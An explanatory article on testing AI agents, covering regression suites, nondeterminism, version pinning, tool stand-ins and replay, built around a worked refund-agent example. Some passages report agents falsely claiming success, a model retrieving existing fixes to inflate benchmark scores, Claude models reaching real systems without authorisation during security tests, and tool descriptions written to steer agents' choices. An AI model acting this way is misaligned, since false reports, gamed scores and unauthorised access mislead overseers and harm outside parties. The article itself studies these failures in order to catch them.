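# Quality engineering for AI agents: regression testing of tool interactions, controlled rollouts and safe failure

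## What an AI agent consists of and why testing its model is not enough

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a payment service or a file system. Companies use agents to answer customers, process claims and write code. Quality engineering for agents covers three kinds of work: testing whether an agent does its job, checking whether a new version does it worse than the old one, and limiting the harm when it fails. Much of this work comes from conventional software engineering, but some of that field's practices rest on assumptions that do not hold for agents.

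### One run of a refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests, with three tools: `find_order` looks up an order, `get_policy` returns the shop's rules for a given situation, and `issue_refund` pays money back. The model receives a definition of each tool but never the code behind it. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definition contains a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types.

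A signed-in customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The code around the model combines the shop's standing instructions (the prompt), the three tool definitions and the customer's message into an input for the model. The model responds with a request to run `find_order` for order 4417. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. *How tool use works*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

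The surrounding code checks that the tool exists, that the argument has the right form and that the order belongs to this customer. It then runs the query, adds the result to the conversation (one kettle, $38.00, delivered six days ago) and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model next requests `get_policy` for damaged goods, and the result is a full refund within 30 days of delivery. On the third pass it emits the call that matters:

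`issue_refund(order_id: "4417", amount: 38.00)`

The code checks the amount against the order's price and the shop's $100 limit for refunds without human approval, then calls the payment service, which accepts the refund. On the fourth pass, the model produces only text, a message that $38 is on its way, and the loop ends. The shop's refund table now has one new row: order 4417, $38.00, processed.

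Developers choose how much of this the model decides. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no order number because the code supplies it. If the customer had clicked on the order first, the shop's agent could work the same way, and the model could no longer refund the wrong order.

A *tool call* is the model's structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The *harness* is the code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and enforces limits. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, including the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the outside world when the run ends, as opposed to what the agent says it did. In this run, the outcome is the row in the refund table.

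In agent testing, a *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one task, and a *grader* is a program, model or person that judges the attempt. A *regression* is something the agent used to do reliably and now does less reliably. If it handled 98 of 100 damaged-goods requests correctly last month and 88 after an update, the drop is probably a regression. To catch regressions, teams keep a *regression suite*, a set of tasks they rerun after every change and expect the agent to keep passing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts the expected pass rate of such a suite at nearly 100%.

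### Model tests and agent tests

A model test consists of one prompt and one graded answer. For the refund case, the prompt could state the price, the delivery date and the policy, and ask how much the customer should get back, which is $38. A model that passes this test every time can still, as part of the agent, look up the wrong order, pay twice, or promise a refund and stop before issuing it.

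| | Model test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A prompt that contains the facts | A customer request, working tools and a prepared test database |
| What runs | The model, once | The model and the harness together, over several passes |
| What the grader examines | The text of the answer | The refund table and, where needed, the trajectory |
| What an error leaves behind | A wrong sentence | A wrong payment, and later steps that rest on it |

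Tasks with more steps are more likely to fail, even when each step is equally reliable. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a four-step refund succeeds about 81% of the time and a forty-step task about 13%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long-running agents, treats this formula as a useful null model rather than an established law. Evidence in the review suggests that runs either go fine or derail badly, with failures concentrated at certain stages.

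Independence fails because each step takes the earlier ones as input. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents as reactive systems, in which an agent observes its environment, updates its internal state and acts, and the action changes what it will observe next. A wrong decision at step 7 may be discovered only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Suppose the refund agent fetches order 4471 instead of 4417, and 4471 is the same customer's order for a $90 coffee machine. Every later step can be correct, since the order belongs to the customer and the amount matches the price and stays under the limit, but the shop still refunds $90 for a $38 kettle.

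Agents rarely catch such mistakes on their own. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified the mistakes in failed runs and found that, when nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its first mistake in about one run in seven. When agents did catch a mistake, it was usually after an error message.

Agents also change the systems they act on, so testers need to track both the history that the model sees and the actual state of those systems. The two can differ. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents mid-task, altered either the history or the system state, and let a model continue. Some of the tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications on top of a database. When a database write had not taken effect, 28% of tasks were completed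 if the tool result reported success and 45% if it reported failure. When the write had taken effect, 49% were completed with the success message and 38% with the failure message.

Rewriting the history to hide an error did not help either. On a second benchmark, where agents fill in a plan entry by entry, the researchers changed the history to show a wrong entry as correct but left the wrong value in the plan. The share of next entries that the agents got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the error raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note. These experiments measure how much damage a mismatch does, not how often mismatches occur. However, mismatches also arose without any intervention on the second benchmark. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed.

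An agent in that position will usually report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs by models from eight families. In one run, the agent said it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Such false claims made up 45–48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Because telecom was the only domain that allowed this, Advani leaves open whether the checking explains the gap. False claims occurred in about 6% of all runs. That is still far too high for a shop that judges its agent by the closing message, so a grader for the refund agent has to check the refund table.

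### What can change between two versions

A conventional program changes when someone edits its code or updates a library. The refund agent has seven parts that can change: the prompt, the model, the tool definitions, the tools' behaviour, the data, the harness code and the settings. The shop controls some of these, but suppliers and other departments control the rest and may change them without warning. Teams therefore keep a *release manifest*, a list of the exact versions that make up one version of an agent.

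Three of the seven parts caused problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about quality to a setting (a lower default for reasoning effort), the harness code (a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn) and the prompt (a new line that capped the length of replies).

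The model can change because its provider withdraws it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected code changes that moved public projects off retired models, and estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date. Not all of those projects had visibly broken; human coders classed 40% of a sample of the late changes as repairs. Changing the model name did not always restore service, because some replacements rejected parameters that the old model had accepted. Other applications failed without a visible error. One that identified dog breeds turned the provider's error into a fixed answer and labelled every dog a Golden Retriever.

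Changes to tool definitions are harder to rank because the evidence is mixed. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the definitions while the tools stayed the same. For a small open model, renaming arguments lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, outdated examples in the description lowered it by 1.3, and adding a similar-looking tool lowered it by 4.7. On another benchmark, all three changes together lowered a stronger closed model's accuracy by 2.5 points. These results suggest that renaming a field hardly matters and that adding an `issue_credit` tool beside `issue_refund` would be the greater concern.

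Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that renaming a field can cause serious errors. They renamed the participants field in their calendar tool from `attendees` to `guests`. Agents that had used the old version in an earlier task often still wrote `attendees`, even with the new definition in their input. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. Across all the fully documented changes in the study, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. Agents that had not done the earlier task nearly always succeeded. Chattopadhyay and colleagues probably got a different result because the models they tested had no earlier calls to copy. A regression suite that starts every trial with an empty memory would miss these failures for the same reason.

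A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same call to two releases of DBHub, a program that gives agents access to databases. Both releases had the same tool definition and were in read-only mode, but the newer one rejected the call and the older one changed the database. Problems can also occur when the definition does change, as it did for `create_repository` in GitHub's tool server. If the optional privacy field is omitted, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If a model composes the call for 1.4.0 and a rollback then routes it to 1.3.0, the repository will be public.

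The data an agent relies on can change during a single run. For example, the shop might shorten its refund window from 30 days to 14 after the agent has read the policy but before it pays the refund. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on such changes. In an insurance-claim task, Claude Opus 5 checked the policy again on its own and succeeded in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only one of ten, but in nine of ten when the software displayed the current policy a second time. The sample was small, and Sonnet's improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

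### Two assumptions that fail

A conventional software test gives a function a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. It assumes that the same input produces the same output and that there is one correct output.

The first assumption fails because the model normally picks its words partly at random, and the services around it vary too. Two trials of the same refund task may involve different tool calls, and one may pass while the other fails. Huo and colleagues point out that a developer who sees a failure may not know whether it comes from a real defect, chance in the model's output or some condition in the environment. Each trial is therefore only one sample of how the agent performs on a task it completes at some success rate, and a regression lowers that rate.

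In software testing, the oracle problem is the problem of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. Huo and colleagues argue that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of responses is acceptable and that the range can depend on context and on who is asking. The refund agent may read the policy before or after the order, and it can word its reply in many ways. A test that requires one sequence of calls will reject good runs. In a flight-booking task described by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. An airline might well agree that this was a failure, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct before a grader can check for it.

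Much of this is easier than it sounds for the refund agent, because few outcomes are acceptable even though the agent can reach them in many ways. The agent should issue exactly one refund, on the right order and for no more than the price, or no refund if the policy forbids it. A program can check each of these conditions, but a model or a person has to judge the tone of the reply.

### What release and recovery add

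Even a good suite covers only the tasks that someone thought to include. The prompt line that harmed Claude Code showed no regression in weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic recommends several layers of checking because no single one catches every problem. One such layer is staged release, which limits how many customers run into a fault. The shop gives the new version to a small share of its customers, compares the results with those of the old version, and returns everyone to the old version if the new one does worse.

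It does not reverse refunds that the new version has already paid. For those, the shop depends on safeguards it set up earlier, such as the $100 limit, a way for the payment service to recognise duplicate requests, and a procedure for recovering money sent to the wrong person.

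## Why the same test gives different results and how to hold conditions fixed

Suppose the refund agent passes 97 of its 100 regression tasks on Monday and 93 on Tuesday, although nobody at the shop has changed anything. The drop could come from randomness in the model's output, the provider's servers, a reworded tool description, the date, or data that Monday's run left in the test database. A few of these causes are outside the engineers' control, but they can remove some and record others so that the old and new versions of an agent are at least tested under the same conditions.

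### Random sampling

A language model produces text in small units called tokens. It scores every candidate for the next token. The serving software then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one candidate at random. A candidate with score *y* gets a probability proportional to e^(*y*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature setting. Lower temperatures favour the top candidate more strongly, and at zero the software always picks it.

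Because of sampling, an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

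A steady total score can hide inconsistent results on individual tests. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one programming agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. A shop needs to know which tasks vary, because a refund task that fails every third time needs attention even if the total score stays the same.

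Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in the scores that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, and it changed how well some agents performed. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, so a team that tests at zero and releases at 1.0 has not measured the performance of the agent it releases. Some models do not let users set the temperature; *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them. A more practical approach is to test at the production temperature and run each task several times.

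### Arithmetic that varies with server load

Outputs still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted models to this effect. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with load and determines how the software splits up its sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

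The company sent one model the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Immediately after that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

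In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five hosted models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature zero. Accuracy on the same set differed by up to 15% between runs. A small model run on their own machines, without the optimisations that speed up serving, gave the same results every time. The models are now old, but the cause lies in how servers work and remains.

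Answers were more stable than wording. On navigation questions, GPT-4o's ten runs agreed on the answer for 99.6% of questions and on the exact text for 46%. Both figures were lower on harder questions. On college mathematics, the runs agreed on the answer for half of the questions and never on the exact text. The arguments of a refund call are more like a short answer than prose, so they should vary less than the agent's closing message. A test that compares the closing message word for word will often fail.

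A team that runs its own model can switch on a deterministic mode in SGLang or vLLM, two widely used serving programs, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that both still run noticeably slower in that mode. The team also has to keep the hardware fixed, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changes the answers. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the mode or the hardware.

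### Model updates behind an unchanged name

A provider may offer a model under a general name that always points to the current version. When the provider switches that name to a new version, scores can shift across many tasks at once, even though the team has changed none of its own files. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

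Requesting a pinned snapshot, a model version with a fixed identifier such as `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`, keeps the model version the same between test runs. Researchers often leave out the version. *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering* (Li and Storhaug, 2026) examined 18 papers on software engineering agents and found that all named their models but only three gave precise versions.

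### How a tool's description changes the agent

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent request the definitions of the tools a server offers. The server's owner can change those definitions at any time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had since changed or disappeared.

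A model chooses between tools using only their names, descriptions and schemas. That text is part of the input it uses to compute the probability of each next token, including the tokens in a tool's name. Suppose the shop has an `issue_credit` tool beside `issue_refund`, and a developer adds "Use this for all complaints about damaged goods" to the description of `issue_credit`. The model becomes more likely to call `issue_credit` when a customer reports a cracked kettle. Conventional tests of the two functions all still pass because their code hasn't changed.

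In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how a tool's description affects whether models choose it. They offered models two copies of one tool and added a sentence to one copy's description calling it the most effective function for the purpose and one to call whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Even when the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the copy listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers tested each edit in both positions. Either choice was harmless in this experiment because the tools were the same, but the same shift between a shop's refund and store credit tools would give customers the wrong thing.

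Wording can also determine whether the model calls any tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked a small model to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, using five wordings of the instruction. Under four of them the model called the counting tool and answered correctly, but under the fifth it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. Across the molecule questions, the accuracy gap between two models typically changed by 17 percentage points from one wording to another, but by only 2 when they put the tool's result directly into the prompt. A second version of the tool description removed this extra sensitivity to wording in the models they tried.

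To measure the effect on whole tasks, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite 123 MCP servers over five rounds. The model imitated the changes developers make while preserving the tools' original functions. Agents then attempted 201 tasks with the original and the rewritten servers, and another model scored their attempts from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
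| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

Adding a tool was associated with a loss of 0.96 points, updating a tool's description with a loss of 0.81, and removing a tool with a loss of only 0.13. Errors in planning and in reading results each rose by about a third, but the agents did not make many more malformed calls. In one task, an agent had found all trains between Beijing and Shanghai by entering the city names. After a new parameter description mentioned station codes, it looked up two stations and searched only those.

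These losses probably overstate the harm that updates do. The researchers wrote and screened the tasks using the original servers, which favours those versions. They also tested older releases of 50 real servers, and the agents did worse with the older tools (by 12.3% for GPT-5.4). Together, the two experiments show that changing the version of an agent's tools can raise or lower its score.

The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing a tool's description lowered the score of the one model analysed more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, each of which lowered it by about five points. A false description leaves the tool working and causes no error message, so nothing alerts the agent to the problem.

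### Versioned tool definitions

A team can keep its own copy of all tool definitions and store their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Before each test run, the harness hashes the definitions it has received and stops if the result differs from the stored hash. The team cannot rely on the public MCP registry for this because, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the registry keeps versions of a server's description, packages and addresses but not of its tool definitions.

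The hash should cover the whole tool definition, including its title and description. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines a related setting, where users must approve a tool again after a change. Pinning whole definitions led to 2,004 new approvals, 807 of which concerned only a description or title. Ignoring such changes may be reasonable for security approvals, but regression tests that ignored them would miss the kind of edit that can redirect an agent to another tool. Existing software is often laxer than either policy. In the version of VS Code that the study examined, approvals are tied to the tool's name and remain valid after its schema changes.

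A tool's behaviour can change even when its definition does not. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, seven tools returned different answers, although none of the recorded server versions had changed. Repeating a few known requests before each test run can reveal such changes, but not reliably, as the study's automatic check rejected only three of the seven tools.

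Developers can also depend less on behaviour that may change. Kim and Kang found that setting the privacy field explicitly in calls to GitHub's `create_repository` kept the repository private whichever version handled the call. The refund agent's harness should state the currency in every call to the payment service instead of relying on a default.

### Dates, live data and leftovers from earlier trials

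A test written on 7 September expects a $38 refund for an order that the test database lists as delivered on 1 September, with a 30-day refund window. When the test runs on 2 October, the agent correctly refuses the refund, and the grader marks it wrong. The remedy is a frozen clock, a test setting that supplies the same date to the harness, the tools and the prompt. All three need it because the agent could otherwise read 7 September in its prompt and 2 October in a policy result, a contradiction that would not arise with a real customer.

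The date given to a model affects its accuracy even when the task has nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models the same questions and changed only the date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's text. Between the best and worst dates of 2024, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better, so the effect acts as noise. These gaps are between the extremes of a whole year, so results from two ordinary test days will usually differ by less.

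OpenAI's servers gave GPT-5.1 the current date even when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the system prompt empty. The model's scores moved by up to 4 points within a week, but two runs on the same day always gave the same score. So even if a shop freezes its own clock, the model's input may still contain the real date. The researchers recommend removing the date where possible and otherwise fixing and reporting it. If the provider allows neither, the shop can run both versions of its agent on the same day.

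Changes in live data are a more obvious cause of different results. If someone cancels an order, the returns department edits the policy, or a search engine ranks a new page first, the expected outcome no longer applies. To keep orders and policies fixed, the test system can restore a stored copy of the database, called a snapshot, before each trial. For web searches and outside services, the team needs recorded or simulated replies.

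Restoring the snapshot before every trial also removes data left by earlier trials. If the first trial refunds order 4417 and the second starts without a restore, the agent may see the refund, correctly decline to issue another, and fail the test. Worse, an agent that does nothing in the second trial can pass because the grader finds the first trial's row in the refund table.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found that such openings can inflate scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

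Each trial therefore needs a fresh environment, with a restored database, new temporary files, empty caches and no access to earlier results. The agent's memory is an exception, because an empty one would hide errors like the outdated field name in the calendar tool. A team can store a realistic memory with the database snapshot and load the same copy for each trial.

### Memory and time limits

Tests run on machines with limited memory, processing power and time, and an agent that exceeds a limit fails even if its plan is sound. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports runs of one Claude model on the programming tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement.

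As resources rose to three times the recommended level, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely changed because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources made the test easier by letting agents install large software packages and run programs that need a lot of memory, so the score rose faster than infrastructure failures fell. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

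Anthropic recommends specifying two values for each task: the resources the system guarantees and a higher limit at which it stops the program. The gap between them allows for brief peaks in resource use, but it should be narrow enough that scores at the two values differ only by noise. The company also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because its servers responded more slowly in busy periods, but it did not measure this.

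A refund agent needs little memory, so timeouts matter more than memory limits. If the harness allows a tool ten seconds and the test copy of the order service takes eleven under load, the agent will look worse on busy days. Graders should label these trials as infrastructure errors and count them separately from the agent's wrong decisions. They should not discard the trials, because a new version that makes more calls may cause more timeouts.

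### The release manifest

The release manifest lists the pinned versions in one place. For the refund agent, it needs one field for each of the seven parts that can change. The entries here are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What the field must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `model-x-2026-09-14` | The provider and the dated snapshot, never the general name |
| Prompt | File version `a41f` | The full text, including anything the harness inserts, such as the date |
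| Tool definitions | Hash `7c09` | Names, descriptions, schemas and the order in which the model receives the tools |
| Tools' behaviour | Order service 5.2.1, policy service 2.8.0, payment interface 2026-06 | The release behind each tool and its default values |
| Data | Refund policy of 1 September 2026 | Documents that the agent relies on; customers' live orders stay outside |
| Harness | Code version `e5d2` | The loop, the checks, the handling of memory and every software library |
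| Settings | Temperature 1.0, 12 passes at most, 10-second tool timeout, $100 refund limit | Every value that someone can change without editing code |

The manifest should record the order of the tools, because Faghih and colleagues found that models tend to prefer the tool listed first. It should also record the date in the prompt, which may affect the result too.

Some conditions belong to the test rather than the release, so a test result needs a second record that lists the database snapshot, the frozen date, the starting memory, the machine's resources, and the actual date and time of the run. With both records, an engineer who sees Tuesday's drop from 97 to 93 can compare two short lists before reading any trajectories. Some of this information can come from recordings of the agent's runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a replay tool of the same name that stores the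 model version and sampling settings with each recorded step.

### What a team cannot pin

A provider can retire a hosted model snapshot even if the shop's manifest names it. The shop can then no longer run the old version of its agent, and its saved scores are its only baseline. The shop should therefore run the old and new models side by side on the full suite while both still work. A team that uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can keep a copy indefinitely, though it then has to maintain the hardware and serving software.

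Outside services can disappear even faster. Liu and colleagues checked remote MCP servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% within twelve weeks. The shop also can't control server load, dates inserted by the provider or unannounced changes to a supplier's tool. Its best option is to alternate trials of the old and new versions during the same hours, so that a slow afternoon or a changed service affects both.

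### Three kinds of repetition

When people call a test reproducible, they may mean that it repeats a run exactly, gives the same success rate again, or leads to the same conclusion under new conditions.

Exact repetition means the same tokens, tool calls and outcome. With a hosted model, a team can get this only by replaying recorded replies. Replay is valuable for debugging because an engineer can change one line of the harness and see whether a known failure disappears. But it cannot show what a new model would do, because the replies come from the old one.

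A regression test needs a repeatable success rate, since a regression is a fall in that rate, but individual runs can differ. If the refund agent passes 97% of trials this week, it should pass close to 97% next week under the same manifest and test conditions. The acceptable difference depends on the number of trials. Exact control of the model's output is unnecessary for this purpose. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes the same argument about controlled processes in which a language model does some of the work.

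It is harder to show that a result holds under new conditions. The shop may find that version B beats version A on a frozen September date with one prompt wording and one database snapshot, but that the order reverses under other conditions. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, changing the date by a single day swapped the top two models on a well-known benchmark. A routine regression test after every change does not need this broader evidence, and varying everything at once would make a drop in performance harder to explain. Before a major release, however, the shop should repeat the comparison with several dates, customer phrasings and recent copies of its data, using the same ones for both versions.

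## Replacing real tools with recordings, simulators and sandboxes

If the shop ran its 100 regression tasks five times each against the real payment service, a single test run could send several hundred refunds. The results would also depend on services that suppliers can change or withdraw. Engineers therefore test with *stand-ins*, which replace real tools or models. A stand-in may be one line of fixed text or a second copy of the whole payment system. The more realistic ones usually cost more, and all of them hide some faults that the real tool would expose.

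### Four kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | What the engineer supplies | What the agent gets back | Cost | Faults it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | One written answer for each tool | The same answer whatever the arguments | Minutes to write, almost nothing to run | Wrong arguments, and replies that the engineer imagined incorrectly |
| Recording | Stored inputs and outputs of real runs | The real tool's past answer | Capture, removal of secrets, and new recordings after changes | Anything that has changed in the tool since the recording |
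| Simulated tool with state | Starting data and rules, or a language model with the tool's definition | New answers that take earlier calls into account | A second implementation to maintain, or a model call for each answer | Rules, limits and errors that the simulator lacks |
| Sandboxed copy | The service's own software, loaded with test data | Answers from the real code | Machines, prepared data and isolation from live systems | Faults that appear only with production data, load or outside partners |

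Fixed replies suit tests that need one particular situation. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at BMW that diagnoses faults in cloud systems. The engineers had the tools return the signs of a known fault, instead of breaking a real test account, and checked whether the agent found the cause.

A fixed reply can also replace the model. In another of their tests, a driver talks to a support agent whose early replies and requests for vehicle and customer data are scripted. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that it books the right appointment. The script ensures that every trial reaches this point in the conversation, which a real model might reach only sometimes.

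If a fake `issue_refund` always returns "accepted", the agent gets the same answer for order 4417 and order 4471, so the test has to check the arguments. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that replaces all the interacting parts with fixed replies reveals little about how those parts work together. Their developers found the tests fast and easy to write, but the researchers did not compare development with and without them.

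Fixed replies also fail when a later answer should depend on an earlier call. After the agent refunds the kettle, `find_order` should show the refund, but a fixed reply would still show an unrefunded order. An agent that checks its own work might then issue the refund twice. A simulated tool with state avoids this by writing the refund to a small database that later lookups read.

A sandboxed copy is more realistic because it runs the service's real validation rules and returns its real error messages. The shop can start a second copy of its own order service, and many payment companies offer a test mode that moves no money. The main danger is that a sandbox can reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests.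 The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The refund agent's sandbox should therefore contain only test credentials that the live payment service rejects, and its network should block every address that the test does not need.

### Recording a run and serving it back

To record a run, a developer first marks every point where the agent's code calls the model or a tool. In Chronicle, the replay tool by Chawla and Koul, this takes a one-line annotation on each function. Developers also mark routing decisions, where the code chooses which part of the agent runs next. The kettle refund has seven marked points, and Chronicle's way of numbering repeated calls would give this recording:

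| Call | Stored input | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| `model[1]` | Prompt, tool definitions, customer's message | Request for `find_order`, order 4417 |
| `find_order[1]` | Order 4417 | One kettle, $38.00, delivered six days ago |
| `model[2]` | The conversation so far | Request for `get_policy`, damaged goods |
| `get_policy[1]` | Damaged goods | Full refund within 30 days of delivery |
| `model[3]` | The conversation so far | Request for `issue_refund`, order 4417, $38.00 |
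| `issue_refund[1]` | Order 4417, $38.00 | Accepted |
| `model[4]` | The conversation so far | Message that $38 is on its way |

Anything else that can vary between runs needs a mark. If the harness reads the clock through an unmarked function, the replay will use the current date instead of the original run's, and Chronicle cannot detect this.

The recorder then has to remove secrets, such as the customer's address or a payment token, before it writes anything to disk. Chronicle does this at recording time and preserves the structure that tests rely on. Each customer should keep the same placeholder throughout, because a call that names `customer-B` may not match a stored input that names the same person `customer-A`. Replay also fails if the recorder stores too little. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that, at its lower levels of detail, keeps only a fingerprint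 of some tool results. A fingerprint can show whether a result has changed, but the replay cannot give it to an agent in place of the result.

During replay, the harness runs normally, but each marked function returns its stored output instead of running. In Chronicle, the third call to a function returns that function's third stored output. If the agent calls a function more or fewer times than in the recording, the replay stops with an error. Chronicle does not detect a change in the order of calls to different functions, as long as the number of calls to each stays the same. Chawla and Koul suggest fingerprinting the whole sequence as a low-overhead fix, but the version they tested did not include this.

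ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to the company's replay tool Kitaru, recommends replaying a run unchanged before trying a new version on it. If the unchanged replay takes a very different path or gets a different grade, the run depends on something that the recording lacks or that the team has not held fixed, so any comparison based on it would be unreliable. Older logs often have such gaps. In an example on the ZenML website, 361 of 412 imported runs are ready for replay, 44 are partly ready and 7 are unusable.

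### Why a fix needs at least one live step

Suppose the shop had no refund limit, and the model once put the order number in the amount field, so `issue_refund` paid $4,417 for a $38 kettle. A developer adds a $100 limit inside `issue_refund` and wants to test it on the recorded incident. If the replay takes every step from the recording, `issue_refund` returns its stored reply, "accepted, $4,417", without running the new code, so the test still fails after the fix.

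If the developer puts the limit in the harness, outside any marked function, even a full replay executes it. Full replay is a sound test of the code between the marked steps, but it cannot test a change inside one of them.

Chronicle solves this with what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. The developer chooses which steps run live with new code, and the recording supplies the rest. For the refund incident, the test replays the stored model output, sends its $4,417 request to the real `issue_refund` function, and checks that the function rejects it. The live function might still pay, so it should be connected to a sandbox.

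Chawla and Koul tested the method on six incidents. In one, much like the kettle example, the agent used an order number as the refund amount. In another, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The other four involved a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. Each agent had three steps: a model call, a tool call and a second model call. The replay used the recorded response for the first model call and ran the other two steps live.

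In all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the fixed code and a version with a harmless edit. It also passed 30 further rewordings that did not affect safety. A comparison test used the same check but replayed every step from the recording. It failed all three versions of the code, so it could not be used to tell whether the fault had been fixed.

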